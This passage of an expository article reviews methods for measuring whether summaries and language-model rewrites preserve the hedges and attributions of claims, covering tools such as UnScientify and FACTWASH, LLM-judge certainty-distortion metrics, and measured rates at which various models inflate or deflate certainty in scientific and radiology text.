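In a scientific paper, a hedge may express the writers' own doubts or those of earlier researchers they cite. Suppose a paper reads "Smith suggested that the gene may cause deafness, and our results confirm it." A summary reporting that the paper found the gene "may" cause deafness understates the finding, because "may" expresses Smith's doubt.

*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) presents UnScientify, a program that tries to detect uncertainty in scientific text and identify whose it is. It first replaces every citation with a standard tag, then compares the sentence with 89 patterns that combine words with their grammatical roles. If one matches, the program checks for wording that cancels the uncertainty, such as "confirm hypothesis H3". Finally, it uses citations, names and phrases like "our study" to attribute any remaining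 uncertainty to the writers, earlier research or both.

The researchers tested UnScientify on 975 sentences from journals in medicine, biology, social science and other fields. It correctly identified whether a sentence expressed uncertainty in 80.8% of cases. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on sentences of this kind, scored 79.9%, and GPT-4 scored at most 73.8% without any training examples. GPT-4 also changed its answer on 98 of the sentences when asked three times. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers had found 880 of the test sentences by searching for known cue words, which helps a pattern-matching program. The result is therefore better evidence that a program that needs little computing power can do this job reasonably well than that it beats a current language model. The comparison scored only whether a sentence expressed uncertainty, so it didn't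 test the more novel part of UnScientify, which identifies whose uncertainty it is.

The annotators judged that only 434 of the 975 sentences expressed scientific uncertainty. Of the 880 sentences found through a cue word, at least 446, just over half, therefore did not. The annotators used a fairly narrow definition, which required a sentence to express missing, insufficient or imprecise knowledge. Even so, a count of the word "may" in papers and summaries will include many sentences that express no uncertainty.

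### Five hard cases

"May" can express permission or possibility. "The suspect may leave the country" could be a judge's permission or a detective's worry. The summary "The suspect is free to leave the country" is wrong if the sentence expresses a worry. It is faithful if the sentence gives permission, though a word-list check would still flag a lost hedge. Annotators can usually tell from the context, but experts disagree about similar cases. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compared BioScope with Genia Event, where annotators labeled individual biological events as certain, probable or doubtful. When a paper mentioned the "ability" of a protein to do something, Genia's annotators treated the event as probable, but BioScope's did not mark a hedge.

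A scientist who is certain that a rival's figure is wrong may still write, out of politeness, "We would suggest that the earlier figure is incorrect." Ningrum and colleagues note that the same modal word can express real uncertainty in one sentence and none in another. A cue annotator sees only "suggest", and a summariser who writes "The earlier figure is incorrect" may have understood the scientist perfectly. Keeping the hedge is still safer, because nobody can reliably distinguish politeness from doubt in a single sentence, and an unnecessary "suggest" does readers little harm.

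In "The minister is reportedly ill", the adverb "reportedly" is both a hedge and an attribution without a named source. Vincze and colleagues argue that such wording involves a different kind of uncertainty, because the source of the opinion is missing. In their example, cell receptors "are traditionally considered" to have a certain function, which Genia's annotators labeled probable and BioScope's left unmarked. If a source text reads "The minister's doctor said he is ill" and the summary reads "The minister is reportedly ill", a checker that looks only for a marker will pass the summary because both sentences contain one, although the reader can no longer tell a doctor's statement from a rumour.

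**"Alleged" before a noun.** BioScope's rule for adjectives limits the scope of "alleged" to the noun phrase that follows. This can be too narrow. In "The alleged fraud cost investors $2 million", the scope leaves out the loss, although there was no such loss if there was no fraud. It can also be too wide. In "Police arrested the alleged killer of two students", the scope includes the students, whose deaths may be undisputed. The allegation is only that this man killed them, and no span of words in the sentence matches that claim exactly.

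A hedge can come in a later sentence than the claim it qualifies, as in "The drug halved deaths. But the trial was small and needs repeating." The first sentence contains no cue, and scopes in BioScope and the CoNLL task never extend beyond one sentence. As with the International Criminal Court's announcement, a summary could quote the unhedged sentence exactly and still mislead. The second sentence is also hard to detect because it has no "may" or "possibly". UnScientify missed a very similar one, in which the writers said their study needed replicating with a larger sample. Attribution labels work better here because their content can span several sentences, but only if the whole passage belongs to one speaker.

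### From marked words to claims

Comparing BioScope with Genia Event also gives a rough measure of how well a marked scope can stand in for a judgement about each claim. In the 8,942 sentences the two collections share, Genia's annotators labeled 1,475 events as probable, and 88% of these lay at least partly within the scope of a BioScope hedge. An uncertain event therefore usually has a hedge cue nearby.

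However, Genia's annotators had labeled as probable only 26% of the 5,056 events that BioScope's hedges covered at least partly. In one sentence, a single "suggest" applied to six events, and the annotators considered two of them uncertain. The others were events like the "changes" in a protein complex, which the writers assumed had happened while suggesting what those changes might explain.

A hedge's scope can include events that are not in doubt. In "The findings suggest that the gas leak caused the evacuation", the scope of "suggest" contains the leak, the evacuation and the link between them, but only the link is uncertain. A summary can therefore mention the evacuation without a hedge and still be accurate. Vincze and colleagues examined a sample of such mismatches, covering negations as well as hedges, and found that 68% involved an event mentioned inside another event. They propose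 using the sentence's grammar to connect each cue to the event it modifies.

A missing cue is therefore a good reason to recheck a claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim's standing has changed. The standing can also change when the cue survives. Suppose a paper reads "The drug lowers blood pressure and may prevent strokes" and the summary reads "The drug may lower blood pressure and prevents strokes". The summary has weakened the first claim and strengthened the second, but a checker that counts cues will find no difference because both sentences contain one "may".

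## How can one measure whether a summary kept a claim's standing?

A summary can keep a marker such as "allegedly" but attach it to the wrong claim, so an evaluator has to compare claims one at a time. The evaluator splits both texts into claims, matches each claim in the source to its counterpart in the summary, labels the standing of both, and compares the labels.

Here is an invented news story:

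> Prosecutors charged the mayor with bribery on Monday. They said she took $50,000 from a builder, who may also have paid for her holidays. A judge issued a warrant for the builder's arrest. The council has suspended the mayor, who denies the charge.

And here is a poor summary of it:

> The mayor, who faces a bribery charge, took $50,000 from a builder. Prosecutors say he also paid for her holidays. Police have arrested him, and the council may suspend her.

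| Claim | In the source text | In the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charged the mayor | Confirmed | Confirmed | Kept |
| She took $50,000 | Alleged by prosecutors | Confirmed | Attribution dropped |
| The builder paid for her holidays | Possible, according to prosecutors | Certain, according to prosecutors | Inflated |
| Police arrested the builder | Left open (a judge issued a warrant) | Confirmed | Stage changed |
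| The council suspended the mayor | Confirmed | Possible | Deflated |
| The mayor denies the charge | Confirmed | Missing | Omitted |

The dropped attribution and the stage change are also inflation, so it helps to record the type of change separately from its direction. Some changes, such as crediting the prosecutors' claim to the police, have no direction.

Matching a summary's claims to the source is difficult. Kwon's tool FACTWASH, which checks what AI systems store as memories, matches each stored sentence to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. If too few words match, the tool reports the stored sentence as uncheckable instead of passing it. It looks for hedges in both the matched sentence and its neighbours, because people write things like "Alice has admin. Not sure though." For negations and attributions, it checks only the matched sentence, because an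 earlier version wrongly applied a "not" in the next sentence to an unrelated claim.

### One count, several rates

Suppose a set of source texts contains 120 hedged or alleged claims, and 70 of them reach the summaries. Of those 70, the summaries keep the standing of 42, deflate 7 and inflate 21. The inflation rate is then

21 / 70 = 30% of the claims that reached a summary,

21 / 120 = 17.5% of all the hedged or alleged claims.

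Readers of the summaries should care about the 30%, because that is how often the claims of this kind that they see are inflated. The 17.5% also depends on how many claims the system leaves out. A second system that passes on only 30 of the 120 claims and inflates 9 has the same 30% rate among the claims it passes on, but an overall rate of just 7.5%. Its overall rate is less than half the first system's, even though the claims its readers see are inflated just as often. A study that reports only one of these rates should at least give the number of omitted claims, so that readers can work out the other.

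Counting plain facts lowers the rate further. If the same texts also contain 280 claims with no hedge or attribution, the 21 inflated claims are only about 5% of the total. But a study of hedged claims alone will tend to find more inflation than deflation even if the model's changes are random, because a heavily hedged claim has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To deal with this, Belem and colleagues ranked their source sentences by certainty and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

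### Labelling both texts

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) made an early attempt at most of this procedure in *Aligning Uncertainty*. They had GPT-4 summarise 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, then mark the expressions of uncertainty in both the articles and the summaries. A program matched each marked clause in a summary to the most similar passage in the article and checked whether that passage contained the same type of uncertainty. The types matched for 426 of the 632 expressions in the summaries, or 67%. Those 426 were 49% of the expressions of uncertainty in the matched article passages.

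These figures are weak evidence of how often summaries inflate a claim's standing. The program checked only summary clauses that contained a marker, so it would have skipped "The mayor took bribes", which has lost its marker. The labels were also unreliable. Two linguists found that 58.8% of GPT-4's original labels were correct on 15 articles. After the model had worked through their corrections, about 80% were correct on two new articles.

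A newer benchmark takes the better approach of starting from the source text. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 hospital documents and extracted 9,184 pairs of a medical problem and the wording that qualifies it. For example, "Pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" gives the pair "pulmonary embolism" and "cannot be excluded". They sorted the wording into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and mentioned only as something to check for. A researcher can then find each problem in a model's summary and check whether "possible pneumonia" has become "pneumonia".

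Du and colleagues extracted the pairs with a list of 91 cue phrases and a set of rules. They didn't use a language model for this because they wanted to avoid testing models against labels that a similar model had written. Two of them checked 891 pairs by hand and found 82% correct on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Because nearly a fifth of the pairs were wrong, a small difference between models is weak evidence that one is better. The benchmark also over-represents documents with many levels of uncertainty, so its error rates don't apply directly to ordinary hospital notes.

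The five levels run from least to most uncertain. A checker that used only a scale like this would miss a summary's change from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia", because the two are equally certain. FactBank's labels avoid this problem by separately recording whether the claimant thinks the event happened.

### Certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues skip the separate labels and ask which of two texts sounds more certain. They define certainty distortion (CD) as the share of rewrites for which δ, the rewrite's expressed certainty minus the source text's, is not zero, and divide it by direction:

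CD = CD↑ + CD↓,

where CD↑ is the share of rewrites with δ > 0 (inflation) and CD↓ is the share with δ < 0 (deflation). If a model inflates 30 of 100 sentences and deflates 15, CD is 45%, CD↑ is 30% and CD↓ is 15%. Averaging δ would hide much of this, because a model that inflated 30 sentences and deflated 30 by the same amount would average zero.

Nobody can observe expressed certainty directly, so Belem and colleagues estimate the sign of δ with an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater. They show OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which is the source. The model reasons about the wording of each and chooses among "Clearly A", "Slightly A", "No Clear Difference", "Slightly B" and "Clearly B".

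Language models often favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ask twice and swap the order. Suppose the source text is Text A the first time and Text B the second:

- "Clearly B" and then "Clearly A" both pick the rewrite, so the pair counts as clear inflation.
- "Clearly B" and then "Slightly A" agree on the direction but not the size, so the pair counts as slight inflation.
- "Slightly B" both times picks the rewrite first and the source text second. The answers contradict each other, and the pair counts as a tie.

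Such contradictions occurred in 7% to 13% of paraphrased scientific sentences, depending on the model that wrote them, and in 10% to 18% of sentences rewritten as news. The researchers asked a stronger model to resolve them, and it judged most of those it could resolve to be ties. Counting the contradictions as ties is therefore reasonable, and if anything makes CD slightly too low.

### Does the judge agree with people?

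To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues asked people to compare 240 pairs of texts on the same five-point scale. They recruited 138 people and excluded 9 who failed quality checks. The other 129 each rated 20 pairs, which gave about 11 ratings per pair.

The raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was this low even though people could take part only if they had picked the majority's answer in at least four of five practice examples.

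The researchers then measured how well each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's, using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rank order. People scored 0.34 on average, and the judge scored 0.47. The judge therefore predicts a group's ratings better than one randomly chosen reader would. But that is easy to achieve when readers agree so little, and 0.47 is still far from a perfect 1.

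Much of the disagreement probably comes from pairs that barely differ. Three of the researchers labelled 150 artificial pairs, and their agreement was about 0.74 where someone had deliberately raised or lowered the certainty but only 0.22 where the certainty was supposed to be the same. FactBank's annotators reached 0.81 partly because they had a strict test to apply and a label for each claimant, whereas Belem and colleagues' raters relied only on their impression of which text sounded more confident.

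With agreement this low, the judge's verdict on a single sentence is unreliable. A rate over hundreds of sentences can still be sound, but only if the judge errs equally often in both directions and its errors are not themselves counted as distortion. The artificial pairs give some idea of whether its errors are balanced. Belem and colleagues ran the judge on 100 pairs of each kind, using an earlier prompt that offered three answers instead of five.

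| How the rewrite was meant to sound | Judged more certain | Judged less certain | Tie | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally certain | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The judge almost never got the direction of a real change wrong, although these changes were easy ones, such as adding "definitely". But with the error rate in the first row, it would report a CD of about 13%, with twice as much inflation as deflation, even for a model that preserved certainty perfectly. Some of those 13 pairs may really have differed, given how little the researchers agreed about them. Even so, a CD in the low teens is weak evidence of any distortion, and a small excess of inflation over deflation could come from the judge's errors.

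Some individual verdicts also look wrong. In one radiology example, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude" in the source sentence, and in the rewrite it is difficult to determine whether there is any. The judge rated the rewrite clearly more certain, perhaps because it uses "is" instead of "would be", but a doctor would learn the same thing from either sentence.

### How big does a change have to be?

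CD counts a slight shift in confidence the same as a complete reversal. When Belem and colleagues counted only "Clearly" verdicts, CD for scientific findings rewritten as news fell from 44–75%, depending on the model, to 4–16%. Four of the five models still made more clear upward shifts than clear downward ones.

The stricter figure is probably too low for some purposes, because a change counts only if the judge's rating is "Clearly" in both orders, but it is closer to what most people would mean by a distorted finding. The broader figure includes changes like "show" to "demonstrate", which few readers would notice in one sentence but could add up over many articles. A hospital might reasonably want to know about every slight shift in a diagnosis, while a newspaper editor would care mainly about the clear ones.

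### Scoring one text at a time

Before LLM judges became common, researchers trained small language models to score a single sentence for certainty. Pei and Jurgens released one such scorer in 2021, and Wuehrl and colleagues described another in 2024. To measure distortion, one scores the source text and the rewrite separately and subtracts one score from the other.

Belem and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer on their artificial pairs. The scorers detected decreases in certainty but mostly missed increases, because they had already scored the original sentences near the maximum. One scorer gave a sentence that read "These findings suggested the importance of" a biological process a 0.997 probability of being certain. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised the probability only to 0.999, so a scorer like this can't measure the loss of a hedge.

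Asking a language model for a score between 0 and 1 didn't help. GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model than the judge, often gave a sentence and its altered version the same score. Being able to compare the versions seems to matter a great deal, since the same model correctly identified 52 of 100 decreases and 69 of 100 increases when it saw both together.

Single-text scorers are still used. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that there is no dedicated metric for overclaiming and uses Pei and Jurgens' scorer as a stand-in. The scorer rates each sentence from 1 to 6, and the study averages the ratings over a whole response. Averaging makes individual changes even harder to see. If the rating of one sentence in ten rises from 3 to 6, the average rises by only 0.3, and an extra hedge elsewhere could cancel part of that.

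Changing the scoring method can change the reported rate more than changing the model does. When Belem and colleagues rescored the same news rewrites with their version of the 2024 scorer, CD was between 29% and 42%. Rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same scoring method and threshold.

### What entailment metrics can catch

Many automatic metrics measure whether a summary is faithful to its source. A common approach tests entailment, or whether the summary's claims follow from the source text. In principle, this should catch any claim that the summary makes more certain than the source does, since an unqualified claim does not follow from a hedged or attributed one.

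Kwon holds that a factuality metric scores a claim as correct even when the summary has dropped its hedge or attribution. This is a plausible prediction, but FACTWASH does not test it on an entailment metric. People who label training data for these metrics may accept a reported claim as true, as most readers did in de Marneffe and colleagues' study. The metrics may also rely on shared words, and a summary that drops "alleged" shares nearly all its words with the source.

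The table applies the definition of entailment to errors discussed earlier. The last column is a prediction based on how these metrics work, not a test result.

| Source text | Summary | Does it follow? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about Luigi Mangione that mentions no shooting of himself | He shot himself | No | Should catch |
| The ICC issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest | Netanyahu arrested | No | Should catch, though the shared word "arrest" may mislead a weak metric |
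| Prosecutors charged Keller with fraud | Keller convicted of fraud | No | Should catch |
| Prosecutors say Keller moved donations | Keller moved donations | No | May miss |
| The drug may help | The drug helps | No | May miss |
| The drug helps | The drug may help | Yes, on a strict reading | Will probably miss |
| "Reasonable grounds to believe" in one paragraph, "are also responsible" in a later one | Only the later sentence, copied exactly | From the sentence, but not from the document | Will miss if it checks against single sentences |
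| Prosecutors charged Keller and described the fraud | Prosecutors charged Keller | Yes | Passes, correctly |

Even a perfect entailment metric would miss deflation, where a summary states a claim more weakly than its source does. If a drug helps, it is also true that it may help, so the weaker summary follows from the source. Checking entailment in both directions would reveal the difference for a single claim, but it can't work for a whole document because a summary never entails everything in its source.

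Two general tests of these metrics give further reason for caution, although neither looked specifically at hedges or attributions. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reworded summaries without changing their meaning and found that the scores of all six metrics it tested shifted to some degree. A lower score may therefore reflect new wording rather than a change in standing. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tried a ready-made entailment model for checking claims against their source sentences, found "significant limitations", and replaced it with a prompted language model.

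Metrics with similar accuracy can also disagree about where the errors are. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two of the best metrics, which scored 76.2% and 77.4% on balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged as unsupported by either metric were flagged by both. For example, if each metric flags 100 claims and 60 of them are the same, they flag 140 different claims and agree on 43% of those. Two teams using different metrics could therefore report the same error rate for a summariser but flag mostly different sentences.

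### Asking the judge narrower questions

One remedy is to ask an LLM judge explicitly about standing. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives its judge a source document, the document's main claim and a model's summary. The judge may call the summary faithful only if the claim's "epistemic strength" is intact, and a separate label covers claims that the summary has weakened. This rubric catches weakening that an entailment test misses. But it also allows summaries to leave out institution names, which is risky when the institution is the source of the claim, as in "The manufacturer's laboratory found that the drug works."

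A checklist goes further by splitting the judgement into many questions. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging summaries, in five groups of six. One group is about certainty. Its questions ask, among other things, whether the summary:

- omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion
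- keeps the difference between "likely", "possible" and "certain"
- credits claims to the same people, studies or evidence as the source does
- turns a preliminary finding into an established fact

Another group includes a question about whether the summary describes something as having happened when it is only planned, proposed or speculative in the source. That is close to the error in "Netanyahu arrested".

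The judge scores each question from 1 to 10. A program averages the scores within each group, and a small neural network, trained on English summaries labelled by people, turns the five averages into a verdict. Sheth and colleagues tested this on news summaries in eight other languages. With the language model Qwen3-235B as the judge, balanced accuracy averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when they just asked the same model whether the summary was faithful. The two earlier checklist methods they tested reached 71.5% and 72.0%.

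The improvement is modest, and it concerns faithfulness in general. That includes errors such as invented numbers, so the result doesn't show how well the judge answers the six questions about certainty. Someone measuring standing should keep the separate answers, because a summary that drops one crucial "alleged" may do well on the other five questions and receive a good average. The questions also overlap heavily. At least six of the 30 are reworded versions of whether the summary presents something uncertain as definite, so adding up the faults would count one lost hedge several times.

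### Word lists, single sentences and whole judgements

FACTWASH uses no language model by default. It looks for hedges, attributions, negations and conditions in the source sentence and flags the stored version if they are missing. How well this works depends on its word lists, which detect negation well (an F1 score of 0.91) but find only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. When the lists mark something as a hedge or an attribution, they are right about 90% of the time.

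The effect of a missed marker depends on whether it is in the source or the record. If the list lacks the source's "scuttlebutt has it", the tool has nothing to compare, so an inflated record passes. If the list includes the source's "sources say" but lacks the reworded attribution in the record, the tool raises a false alarm. If the list finds 49% of attributions and its misses in the two texts are independent, the tool would wrongly flag about 25% (0.49 × 0.51) of the records that kept an attribution. The real figure should be lower, because a rewrite often reuses the source's words.

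Longer lists of terms can still miss most hedges and attributions they weren't built to catch. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to catch them, which raised the share found from 25% to 92%. The expanded list found 14% of a similar set written afterwards. Three more rounds of additions, drawn from other collections, raised that to 29%.

A language model can recognise hedges and attributions that are not on a word list. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether it contained a hedge or an attribution and which words showed this. The model was never given the other text or asked to judge whether there was an error, and the program rejected any answer that quoted words not in the sentence. This method beat the word lists by 17 percentage points on hedges and 15 on attributions, with about the same precision.

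These gains in finding markers in single sentences did not carry over to catching bad records. When Kwon let the model raise flags on records the word lists had passed, it caught no additional errors in real records, and all three flags it raised were wrong. In the released tool, the model can only withdraw flags.

An alternative to word lists is to show a language model both texts and ask it to judge the summary. Kwon did this with the question "would this memory mislead someone reading it later?" One set of test records came from a live memory system, and Kwon wrote the other using phrasing meant to evade the word lists.

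| Records | Checker | Flags that were correct | Bad records found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (20 of 44 bad) | FACTWASH | 73% | 95% |
| Real | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Real | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 50% |
| Unusual phrasing (26 of 46 bad) | FACTWASH | 100% | 58% |
| Unusual phrasing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 92% |

The judges did well when the source contained a blatant phrase like "rumor has it" and poorly on ordinary records. When they passed a bad record, they explained that it "accurately captures the core fact", which suggests that they checked whether the claim survived and ignored its standing.

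That may be due more to the question than to the models. "Would this mislead someone?" doesn't mention hedges or attributions, and a judge given Sheth and colleagues' certainty questions might do much better. The comparison also favours FACTWASH, because Kwon had used the running system's records to set the tool's matching threshold. The real set has only 20 bad records, so each one counts for five percentage points. The result is good evidence against relying on a vague question, but weaker evidence against LLM judges in general.

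On 4,800 sentences from machine-written news summaries, FACTWASH blocked 37.5% of those that all three human annotators had considered free of errors. Part of Kwon's explanation is that a news summary can properly drop "according to the AP", whereas a memory record should keep it. Counting every lost attribution as an error will therefore overstate the problem in news, though ignoring them all will miss accusations whose attribution was dropped.

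### When the scorer is wrong

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of writing uncertain notes for an AI memory. Kwon wrote the notes, so their original standing was known and didn't need labelling. A language model given only the stored memory then classified each claim as stated as established fact (inflated), stated with a qualification (kept) or absent (omitted). On a sample of 50 labelled by hand, the model's agreement with the hand labels had a kappa of 0.75.

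An earlier pilot counted specific marker words, so it recorded a loss when "(unconfirmed)" became "pending confirmation", although the meaning had survived. A model later replaced this count. When a memory contained two markers, the model listed both in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded the standing as lost in the cases where it had been most clearly preserved. The bug affected 6% of the trials run up to that point, unevenly across the two kinds of note. With the bug, one kind appeared to preserve standing 9.3 percentage points more often than the other. After Kwon fixed it and reran the same test, the difference was 4.0 points.

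## How often do models change certainty in scientific and medical text?

Language models often change how certain a scientific sentence sounds. The change is usually slight, and most models raise certainty more often than they lower it. The medical evidence conflicts. In one study of hospital notes, models turned about two in five qualified diagnoses into definite statements, while in another they almost never did.

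### Rewriting single sentences

The most detailed figures come from Belem and colleagues, who gave five models 397 one-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased all of them. They also rewrote the scientific findings for *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences. The table shows certainty distortion (CD), the share of rewrites that an LLM judge rated as more or less certain than the original.

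| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |

Most of these shifts are small, and only 4% to 16% of the news rewrites are clearly more or less certain than the original. The judge's errors alone may account for figures in the low teens.

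Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 inflated claims (made them more certain) 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated them (made them less certain), in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was nearly even on science, with 0.9 inflations per deflation, but inflated three times as often as it deflated on radiology. Llama 3.3 was even on science and was the only model to deflate more than it inflated on radiology, with 0.6 inflations per deflation. Llama's radiology result may come from the judge rather than the model. When Belem and colleagues rescored those paraphrases with an older scorer that rates one text at a time, 11.8% were more certain than the original and only 1.2% were less certain.

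Many of the overstatements come from changing a single verb. Where one paper read "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact", Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it. In another paper, three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements as breaking an industry rule. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as doing so, which implies that the advertisements did break the rule.

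Asking for news style added 27 points to Claude's CD and 15 to Gemini's. For example, one research team wrote that its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude and Gemini both wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that", and its tendency to keep the source's verbs probably explains much of its lower rate. Shortening was only part of the cause, because several models inflated certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

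Belem and colleagues also compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. So for most models, the fact that hedged claims have more room to gain certainty doesn't fully explain why the models raise certainty more often than they lower it. Claude and Gemini also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the most certain findings.

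Radiology is much less affected than science. Belem and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data included many general scientific claims, whose familiar wording the models reuse, but nothing about a particular patient's chest. The prompts may matter just as much as the subject matter. The prompt for paraphrasing science told the models to avoid copying phrases, which encourages them to replace words like "may" and "suggests". The prompt for paraphrasing radiology had no such rule, and the one for simplifying radiology told the models not to add interpretations.

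### Rewriting a rewrite

A finding may pass through a press release, a news story and then a chatbot's summary of that story. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase its own output, up to five times in all. They compared every version with the original.

For the scientific findings, nearly all of the change happened in the first paraphrase. For the radiology sentences, the inflation rate kept rising, and by the fifth paraphrase it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than after the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 inflated 20% of sentences after the first paraphrase and 40% after the fifth. The deflation rate hardly changed, and stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

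In one chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates "suggested by" the image, and then infiltration "evidenced by" it. An editor who compared each version only with the one before might approve every step. A model that sees only the latest version also can't restore a hedge that an earlier step removed. In the radiology chains, versions that had become more certain than the original rarely reverted.

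Belem and colleagues suggest that the radiology sentences may keep drifting because they contain more markers that can be lost, about three times as many per 100 words as the scientific findings. Ordinary reports contain fewer markers than this selection, so they would probably drift less.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues then tested larger models from three of the five families on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table shows the two directions of CD separately.

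| Model | News, inflated | News, deflated | Radiology, inflated | Radiology, deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
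| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

In news rewriting, the larger Claude models inflated certainty far less often than the smallest one. The largest GPT model also inflated certainty less often than the smallest, but it lowered it more often, so the combined rates were similar, at 46% for the largest and 44% for the smallest. The largest GPT model made findings sound weaker twice as often as stronger. The newer and larger Gemini model inflated certainty as often as the smaller one. In radiology text, size made no consistent difference in any family.

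GPT-5.4 mini has the lowest rates. It is also the judge, but bias towards its own writing probably doesn't explain the result, because the older scorer ranked the three GPT models in the same order.

### Whole documents

People usually ask models to summarise whole documents rather than single sentences, so Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 research abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. They chose abstracts from 2020 to ensure that people had written them. The models also paraphrased and simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports.

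The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in the abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in the radiology reports. In the abstracts, they made claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they made them less certain. In the reports, that ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

Part of the drop comes from the plain observations, such as "The right lung is clear", that make up most of an X-ray report and dilute the rate. These reports have about six sentences, so a 5% rate still means roughly one changed sentence in every three reports.

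These figures are also less reliable than the ones for single sentences. The judge had to find each claim's counterpart in the rewrite before comparing the two, and nobody has tested this procedure against independent human ratings. The researchers tested the radiology version on 160 pairs they had built and found that the judge's ratings generally followed the intended changes, but they had used the same pairs to improve the judge's instructions. They did not run this kind of test on the version for abstracts.

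The earlier study of GPT-4's summaries by Kolagar and Zarcone is less alarming. The articles contained about 1.5 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words and the summaries about 2.7, so GPT-4 did not simply remove hedges to save space. It did worst with conditional expressions. Only 12 of the 35 in the summaries matched a passage in the article that also set a condition. These counts are rough because GPT-4 made most of the labels itself.

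The overall rate at which models change certainty also depends on the mix of subjects tested. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used the language model GPT-OSS 120B to rate articles from many journals. Nearly all articles in most fields contained hedges, but fewer did in a journal of fractal mathematics and one of electronics. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences. A test set drawn mainly from psychology therefore gives a model more hedges to lose than one drawn from mathematics.

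### How much do people exaggerate?

Journalists also change certainty. Each of the 397 scientific findings came with a sentence from a real news story about it, so Belem and colleagues had the same judge assess those sentences. The journalists' sentences had a CD of 23.9%, about half the lowest rate for a model writing in news style.

Belem and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The journalists were writing whole articles, drawing on other information and following their own editorial aims, rather than rewriting a single sentence on request. The selection of pairs may also have made the journalists look better. The researchers kept only pairs that human raters scored at least 4 out of 5 for reporting the same finding, so a journalist's sentence that badly overstated a finding might have been excluded. The models' rewrites were not filtered this way.

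People have a worse record in older research. Citing three studies, Belem and colleagues put the share of scientific findings that people exaggerate when communicating them to the public at around 30%. A 2009 study traced cancer genetics coverage from press releases to newspapers. A 2016 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined exaggerations and caveats in press releases and health news. A 2024 study sorted distortions in reports of scientific findings into finer types. Because the studies covered such different material, 30% is only a rough guide, and subtracting it from a CD wouldn't show how much worse the models are.

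Language models may also be removing hedges from papers before anyone summarises them. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use, hedges in the abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. Researchers' writing tools could explain the drop, but so could a change of fashion in a fast-growing field. If the tools are responsible, comparing a summary with its source will not reveal the hedges they removed.

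### Claims that become broader

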